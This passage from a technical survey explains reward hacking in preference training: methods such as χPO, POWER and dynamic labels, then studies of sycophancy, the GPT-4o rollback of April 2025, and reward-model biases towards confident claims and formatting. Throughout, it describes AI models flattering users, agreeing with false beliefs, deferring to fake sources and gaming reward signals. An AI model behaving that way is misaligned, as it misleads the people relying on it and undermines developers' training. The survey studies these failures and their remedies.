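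This guarantee is compatible with the finding that χPO suffers from both types of reward hacking because the two rest on different assumptions about where the data comes from. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the preference pairs. If that were true, C would be compared with another answer in about 26% of comparisons in version 2 of the Type I case, and in about 49% in the Type II case. A thousand comparisons would include hundreds with C, and one odd label would hardly matter. Rashidinejad and Tian allow the data to come from elsewhere, so C can be common in the reference model's answers but almost absent from the dataset. χPO then treats C as much more reliable than the data warrants.

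Both results are correct, and which one is relevant depends on how a developer gets the data. Sampling pairs from the model about to be trained comes close to meeting the conditions of the guarantee, but using an existing preference dataset does not.

### Planning for the worst case

An ensemble of reward models can apply pessimism by lowering the scores of answers on which its members disagree. Research on learning from fixed datasets uses a more general form of pessimism. Suppose the reward estimated from the data is 0.6 for A, give or take 0.1, and 0.9 for C, give or take 0.6. C has the higher estimate, but a pessimist picks A because its worst case is better, 0.5 against 0.3.

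*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that picking the option with the highest estimate is safe only if the dataset covers every option well, since a poorly measured option may come out on top by luck. A pessimistic choice needs good coverage only of the option it is meant to match. How far it falls short of the best option is limited by the uncertainty about that option, however poorly the dataset covers the others.

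POWER, the method that Rashidinejad and Tian propose against Type I reward hacking, builds this idea into preference training. It looks for the policy π that does best against the least favourable reward function r, where r minimises

L(r) + η · [average of r under π − average of r over chosen answers + α · H(π)]

L(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps r close to the labels. η sets how much weight the worst case gets. H is a weighted entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers, and α is the weight on H.

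This helps because the worst-case reward function can mark down a rarely compared answer without raising L(r) much, but it cannot do the same to a well-tested one. Suppose the data suggests that an answer is 1 point better than its rival. Scoring it 1 point worse instead raises L(r), counted as a sum over comparisons, by 1 if the evidence is a single win and by 46 if the evidence is 73 wins in 100 comparisons.

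Solving this problem for every possible reward function would be impractical. Under certain conditions, though, it reduces to a single loss that a developer can minimise much like DPO's. For a pair whose answers have lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻|, the loss is

−log σ( α [ log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻| + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻| ] ) − ηα · log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺|

The first part of the loss resembles SimPO, with a margin that depends on the lengths of the two answers. The second part is a supervised term, adjusted for length. The loss doesn't use a reference model.

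POWER succeeds in the Type I example because of its supervised term. C is only one of the N chosen answers, so the term favours A and B over C. With 1,000 comparisons, POWER finds the best policy for any η above about 0.005. The proof assumes little about the first part of the loss except that its slope is bounded, so it appears to extend to DPO with a supervised term, a case Proposition 1 leaves out.

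POWER's theoretical advantage over that older method comes from the entropy. With a KL penalty, the guarantee weakens as the best policy gets further from the reference model, so a method may learn too little from good answers that the data covers well but the reference model rarely writes. With entropy, the guarantee doesn't depend on that distance. Weighting by length also matters, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of up to 2,000 tokens, ordinary entropy can reach about 21,600, while the weighted version can't exceed about 18.

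The main theorem for POWER shows that its average true reward falls short of any given policy's by at most a constant divided by √N. The constant depends on how well the data covers that policy, measured by how badly a reward function could misjudge the policy's answers while remaining accurate on the pairs in the dataset. Coverage can be good even if those exact answers never appeared in the data, as long as accuracy on the data guarantees accuracy on them.

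Some of the assumptions are demanding. The set of possible reward functions must include the true reward, and it must satisfy a condition similar to convexity for the worst-case problem to reduce to the simple loss. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy a comparable condition in the theory behind DPO with a supervised term, and they show that without convexity, that method loses this kind of guarantee. POWER's derivation seems open to the same objection.

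### Why pessimism cannot prevent Type II

POWER fails in the Type II example at every setting of α and η, losing 0.24, as much as DPO. This is consistent with its theory, since POWER is only guaranteed to match policies that the data covers well. The best policy here relies on C, which the data hardly covers.

Pessimism makes the mistake more likely because it assumes the worst about C, when the right decision was to leave C alone. The two cases offer almost the same evidence, one comparison involving a rare answer, but they call for different fallbacks. Pessimism treats an uncertain answer as bad, which works if the reference model is poor. If the reference model is already good, we can trust it and keep the answer as likely as it was.

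Rashidinejad and Tian also propose dynamic labels, which take the second approach for rarely compared pairs. Each pair's label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded preference. During training, the label moves towards the value that would make the policy's current preference correct, at a speed set by γ. Meanwhile, the policy moves towards the label at a speed proportional to how often the dataset compares the two answers. For common pairs, the policy reaches the label before the label has changed much. For rare pairs, the label adjusts to the policy first, so the training signal fades and the policy stays roughly where it started.

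Suppose the labels favour an answer 75% of the time, but the reference model favours it only 25% of the time. If the policy's speed is 100 times γ, the policy favours the answer 73% of the time at the end of training. If the speed is a tenth of γ, it favours the answer only 26% of the time. The theorem behind the method formalises this for three-answer examples and similar simple settings. Preferences on pairs compared less often than one threshold stay close to their starting values, while preferences on pairs compared more often than another threshold approach the frequencies observed in the labels.

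The version for language models differs from the one analyzed here. The theory uses the frequency with which one answer beats another, but in a real dataset each pair usually appears once. The language-model version therefore sets the frequency to 100% for whichever answer won, and every label drifts at the same rate. The algorithm does not count how often similar answers appear. Coverage can still matter indirectly, because many similar pairs would move the policy together before their labels had faded, but the theorem does not cover this effect.

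Dynamic labels also have a drawback. If the reference model is wrong about a rare kind of answer and the only label is right, the method will discard the correction. In the combined method, POWER-DL, the developer has to balance the two risks by setting η and γ. Rashidinejad and Tian analyse its two parts separately and do not prove a guarantee for the combination.

### Tests on language models

The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in four settings. In the two "base" settings, other models had written the answers in the preference data. One setting used about 7,000 pairs from Helpsteer2, and the other used about 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the two "instruct" settings, the model to be trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

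These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They include a correction for length:

| Method | Helpsteer2 base | Helpsteer2 instruct | UltraFeedback base | UltraFeedback instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
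| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL came first in every column, and dynamic labels raised POWER's scores by between 2 and 4 points. POWER-DL's lead was less consistent on other measures. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, χPO beat it by 35.8% to 34.8% in the Helpsteer2 instruct setting.

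χPO's results fit the theory well. It did about as well as DPO when the model wrote its own training answers, as its guarantee assumes, and much worse when other models did. But the likely reason for its weak results in the base settings is excessive caution. If good answers in the dataset are ones that the reference model seldom writes, χPO's strong penalty keeps the policy from learning them. That is a failure to learn from the data, which is the opposite of being misled by it.

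Other comparisons make it hard to attribute POWER-DL's lead to fewer lucky and unlucky labels. SimPO, which has no protection against either type, did much better than DPO in the Helpsteer2 base setting. Like POWER, it divides by answer length, so that division may account for a good part of POWER's advantage too. DPO with a supervised term, which seems to avoid the failure in the Type I example, did no better than DPO in either base setting. If rare answers were the main problem, POWER-DL's lead over DPO should shrink when the model writes its own answers. It shrank from 13 points to 6 with Helpsteer2 but stayed at about 5 with UltraFeedback.

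The results on GSM8K are also mixed. In the Helpsteer2 base setting, the starting model solved 37.1% of problems. Accuracy fell to 32.5% with DPO and 23.4% with SimPO, but only to 36.5% with POWER-DL. It rose to 42.1% with DPO plus a supervised term and to 41.7% with χPO. The paper reports a gain of 7 points for POWER-DL in the UltraFeedback base setting, but this figure is doubtful. The paper's results table lists identical scores on all eight tasks for POWER-DL and a rival method, ROPO, which suggests a copying error.

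A win rate averages over all prompts and all causes, so none of these results shows how often either type of reward hacking occurs in a language model. The experiments did not include a direct test, which would involve finding rarely compared kinds of answer, collecting many more labels on them, and checking whether the policy had promoted or demoted those whose original labels were misleading. The results support POWER-DL as a training method for models of this size, but the evidence that lucky and unlucky labels do serious harm comes mainly from the three-answer examples.

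A method can also be called pessimistic without treating rare answers differently. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, add a learned reference point for each prompt. Training pushes chosen answers above this point and rejected answers below it, so the method can also use unpaired answers. They interpret the reference point as a penalty for uncertainty. But the penalty depends only on the prompt, so it reduces the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged and cannot by itself lower a rarely compared answer relative to a common one.

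### Can caution make later reward hacking worse?

Developers sometimes follow DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious first stage leads to more reward hacking in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version on GSM8K problems against three small reward models. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31 at β = 0.31 to 43 at β = 1 and 146 at β = 2.38.

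The measure is unreliable. It divides the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their values at the start of the second stage, subtracts one ratio from the other, and adds up the positive differences. Dividing by a starting value close to zero can produce enormous numbers, and in the run with the lowest β the difference reached about −3 million. Because the measure ignores negative differences, that run still received the best score. With only three settings of β, the damage would also rise with β one time in six by chance.

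β differed in the second stage as well. The penalty for moving away from the DPO policy was proportional to the β of the first stage, so the experiment cannot show which stage caused the differences.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leads it into areas where the reward models are unreliable, but their measurements do not fit this explanation. The three policies had almost identical entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious policy gained a little entropy in the second stage. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two. Sahoo and colleagues state in the main text that entropy cannot rise with β, but conclude in the appendix proof that it cannot fall. It is reasonable to ask whether caution in one stage causes trouble in the next, but this experiment offers little evidence either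 way.

### What a fixed dataset cannot provide

Poor coverage can cause some errors even when chance hasn't skewed the labels. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. A policy that cannot fit every pair therefore fits the rare ones less well. Doubling the dataset without changing the proportions would reduce the errors due to chance, but not the error due to this weighting.

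Better algorithms also have limits. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from a fixed set of preferences, and the bound rises as coverage of the best policy declines. If another model wrote the answers, the relevant coverage is that model's. Pessimism, entropy and dynamic labels determine what a policy does when information about an answer is missing, but someone has to compare the answer again to supply that information. In both of the three-answer cases, the reference model gave C fairly often but the dataset almost never included it, so labelling a few hundred new pairs sampled from the reference model would have been enough to correct either mistake.

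## Why do preference-trained models agree with users who are wrong?

A few hundred extra labels can correct a random mistake, but not a bias that most labellers share. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, is the clearest failure such a bias can cause.

### What early preference data rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

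*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined whether the training data encouraged models to agree with users who are wrong, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then used these features to predict which answer the labeller had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

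Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer labellers preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. However, the sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a related reward model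 to select each one from 4,096 samples.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 samples made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and slanted its feedback further towards what users wanted to hear. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too. We therefore can't predict how training will change a model just from knowing that the labels favour agreement.

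### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this change. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For the policy π that maximises reward minus the KL penalty,

average of g under π − average of g under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the reference model's answers to one prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so they write exp(βr) instead.

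The formula follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The average of g under the policy is then the reference model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference model's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. The same steps work for any other behaviour we can score, such as hedging or using lists.

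Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The reference model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. The reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0.5. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for agreement and 2.72 for correction, so

Z = 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72 = 3.65

Cov = 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 2.72) = 0.75

The rate of agreement rises by 0.75/3.65, or about 20 percentage points, to 40%. These are the results for other starting points and penalties:

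| Reference model agrees | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 40% | 97% |
| 1% of the time | 3% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a confident reference model offers some protection. If it agrees with the user a share p of the time, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to zero. But this protection can fail when β is small. In the bottom row of the table, a reward difference of half a point makes a model that almost always corrected the user agree more often than not.

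Rewards vary among both agreeing and correcting answers, so a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the rest score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If the reference model agrees half the time, training with β = 2 raises agreement to 55%. Training with β = 0.5 lowers it to 15%, because the policy concentrates on the few corrections that score 3. A few overrated agreeing answers could just as easily raise agreement.

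When β is large, the tails matter less and the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with a change of N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking affect the change.

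### Which labels make agreement pay

A reward model learns whether to favour agreement by training on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), over such pairs drawn from the reference model, where q is the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting ones. When the average is positive, training with a large enough β increases sycophancy.

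Labellers can prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still give agreement a lower average reward than correction. For example, suppose all the correcting answers to a prompt are equally good. Nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other one in ten is offensive and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the polite answers and −4.6 for the offensive ones, an average of −0.09. Agreement therefore gets the lower average reward, because the few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

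This exception helps little in practice. The model can learn to avoid the offensive answers and keep the polite ones, so in this example agreement falls only if β is above about 10. With β = 1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 57% of the time afterward.

If the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds and the difference in mean reward can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the average log-odds is large compared with the reward model's error in predicting the labels.

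They suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to a labeller who does not share the user's belief. Or the labeller may hold the same false belief and think the answer is right. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so they conjecture, but have not tested, that this practice produces more sycophantic models than using independent labellers.

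### Does the measured reward predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by adding a user's opinion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 answers with three open reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

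Answers that corrected the user had the higher average reward on most prompts, but answers that agreed had the higher reward on about 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They next ran best-of-N with a different language model, splitting the prompts by whether agreeing with the user or correcting them had earned more reward. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had earned more, and less sycophantic where correction had. The effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall. The language model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before it.

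The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. Besides changing agreement, the two instructions may have changed tone or length, which the researchers did not control for. In some prompts the user suggests the correct answer, and one prompt asks about a favourite colour, so rewarding agreement in those cases is not a mistake. The reward models are small, and commercial developers may use much better ones.

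The theory should also apply to DPO, because DPO has the same ideal solution given unlimited data and a flexible enough policy. But the experiments covered only best-of-N and PPO.

### A penalty for agreement

If a reward model favours agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt:

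λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. In the Sydney example, λ is 0.5, the difference between the two rewards, so the policy agrees 20% of the time, as the reference model did. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, so it loses as little as possible of what training was meant to achieve.

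The penalty leaves the reference model's own sycophancy in place. It also requires a detector that can identify both false user beliefs and answers that endorse them. Endorsement can be subtle, as when an answer helps with a plan without questioning its false premise. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so a developer would probably use one value for all prompts, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average.

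Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

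In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

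This could happen without any signal becoming worse. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 2 points above a correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the correction's combined score is 0.4 points higher. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much each change had contributed, so the role of the ratings is plausible but unproven.

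OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch, partly because none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this failure because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the reward. If users rate agreement highly, a more sycophantic model will score well on both the reward and the trial. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delay.

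### Do users prefer sycophantic answers?

Experiments suggest that models often agree with users who are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people who had given advice on similar questions. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

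The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher.

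Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. The preference was much the same in the other two experiments, which used Reddit dilemmas with a clear verdict against the poster. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so their results show that user feedback can reward sycophancy, but not how much sycophancy a model would learn from that feedback.

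### How strong is the bias in preference datasets?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker preference in three datasets of human labels. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in this table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

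| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, which weakens the common explanation that labellers simply like flattery. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid claims about morality or personal relationships. These voters usually judge answers to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they do so. However, the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, any of which could explain the pattern.

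A weak bias in the labels can have a large effect on a policy. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 1.4 times as often as it lost. A reward model that attributed this entirely to agreement would score agreeable answers about 0.35 points higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then multiply the odds of agreement by about 35. A good reward model would avoid this by also learning when agreement is deserved. But if most users in the data are right, the labels contain little information about the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they could not measure how much of the bias a policy picks up.

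Replacing human labellers with a language model does not necessarily remove the bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that followed these instructions.

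For each of 20 values, the researchers compared a judge that emphasised the value with one that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, and by the end the first kind of judge produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

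### Sycophancy without preference training

Models can also become more sycophantic by imitation alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the answers in real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the new answers using supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs or a reward model.

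The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Three of the models also went through the same training with answers rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the increase. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing tends to come with a reluctance to contradict people, and that models learn the two together.

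This makes it harder to tell why a finished model is sycophantic. The cause may be biased preference labels, but it may also be initial training, example answers or an instruction to be friendly. Preference training could also increase sycophancy indirectly, because a model rewarded for warmth might become more sycophantic as it becomes warmer, even if labellers never prefer a false answer to a true one. The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it.

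### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 recent models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made every model more sycophantic, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini, one of the older models in the test. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were synthetic and the messages deliberately difficult, so these rates do not measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

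A model that resists users who are wrong may still accept errors from other sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a wrong answer that came either from a user claiming expertise or from a "verified source". The "verified source" led seven of the models to change between 45% and 88% of their initially correct answers, and it swayed most of them more than the user did. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

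Deference to users and deference to sources also seem to depend on partly separate processes inside a model. In Qwen3.5, Kumar and Chopra removed a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with sources. Agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 points, but agreement with wrong users fell by only 17. Removing the corresponding pattern for users reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may therefore not stop it from repeating errors in search results.

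## Which other features earn reward without improving the answer?

Agreement with the user is one of many spurious features. Others include bold text and the word "goblin". To show that such a feature causes reward hacking, researchers need evidence that reward models give higher scores to answers that contain it and that policies trained on those scores produce more of it.

As with sycophancy, a biased reward can have little effect on behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. Suppose a feature adds half a point of reward and β = 0.1. If the reference model uses bold text in 30% of its answers, the optimal policy uses it in about 98%. But if the reference model invents a court case in one answer in a million, the optimal policy does so in only about one in 7,000.

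The evidence differs a good deal between features:

| Feature | Example | Do reward models favour it? | Do trained policies pick it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Confidence: 9" after a wrong answer | Yes | Yes |
| Formatting | Bold text | Usually | Yes |
| Verbal habits | Mentions of goblins | Yes, in one case at OpenAI | Yes |
| Signs of authority | An invented court case | Sometimes | Not tested in the same study |
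| Position | Picking the first option listed | Yes | Not tested in the same study |
| Model style | Text typical of one language model | Weakly | Not tested in the same study |
| Refusals and templates | Refusing a harmless request | Mostly not, in one related test | Yes, with hand-written rewards |

### Confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models. When two answers differed only in this number, reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher number. This happened with both good and bad answers, and also with a DPO-trained model's implicit reward.

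Fein and colleagues found a similar bias against hedging. They compared plain answers ("The answer is 12") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"). Hedging the correct answer made five reward models an average of 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a plain wrong answer. The drop ranged from 9 points for an old reward model to 31 for a small recent one. On school mathematics questions, each of the five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time.

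Some preference for directness is reasonable when the answer is correct, but when the answer is wrong, the hedged version is better because it warns the reader. On the mathematics questions, the four newer reward models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 6% of the time.

Policies also express more confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The ratings varied widely before this training, but most were near the top of the scale after PPO or DPO.

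This did not always make the ratings less accurate. Calibration error measures the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so a model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2. Ordinary PPO reduced this error in 9 of 12 comparisons with Llama 3 8B, largely because the answers improved. When the model reasoned step by step on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98% before training and nearly 100% after.

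The prompts in ordinary PPO training did not ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias towards high ratings had little chance to act. Leng and colleagues therefore ran PPO again with the same reward model, but asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They also tried two remedies. These are the results for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, where a separation score of 0.5 means that the ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones:

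| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With the confidence prompts, the model's ratings became almost useless even though its answers were slightly more accurate. This is good evidence that the policy learns the bias when training allows it.

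The first remedy trains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second removes the rating before the reward model scores the answer, then calculates the reward as

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score, m is a running average of scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points if s = 0.9 and loses 0.8 if s = 0.1. For an answer 1 point below average, the adjustments are reversed. Both remedies treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as a correct one, so they could teach the policy to be confident about errors that the reward model fails to notice.

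### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected 200 answers with each of several formatting features and made a copy of each answer without the feature. This table shows how often different judges preferred the original:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic (a model that compares answers in words) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
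| ArmoRM (a reward model) | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX (a reward model) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| Zephyr (a DPO-trained model's implicit reward) | 38% | 50% | 27% | 58% |

Some judges dislike a feature that others favour. A rate above 50% isn't always a mistake, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. But bold text is very unlikely to improve 98% of the answers that contain it.

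People seem to share some of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers contained bold text and lists more often than rejected answers did, but they saw no such pattern for emojis or links. The answers also differed in quality, so the votes are weaker evidence than the matched copies.

Very little data can create a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few hundred pairs in which the formatted copy always won. They trained a reward model on each mixture:

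| Added pairs, relative to the dataset | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

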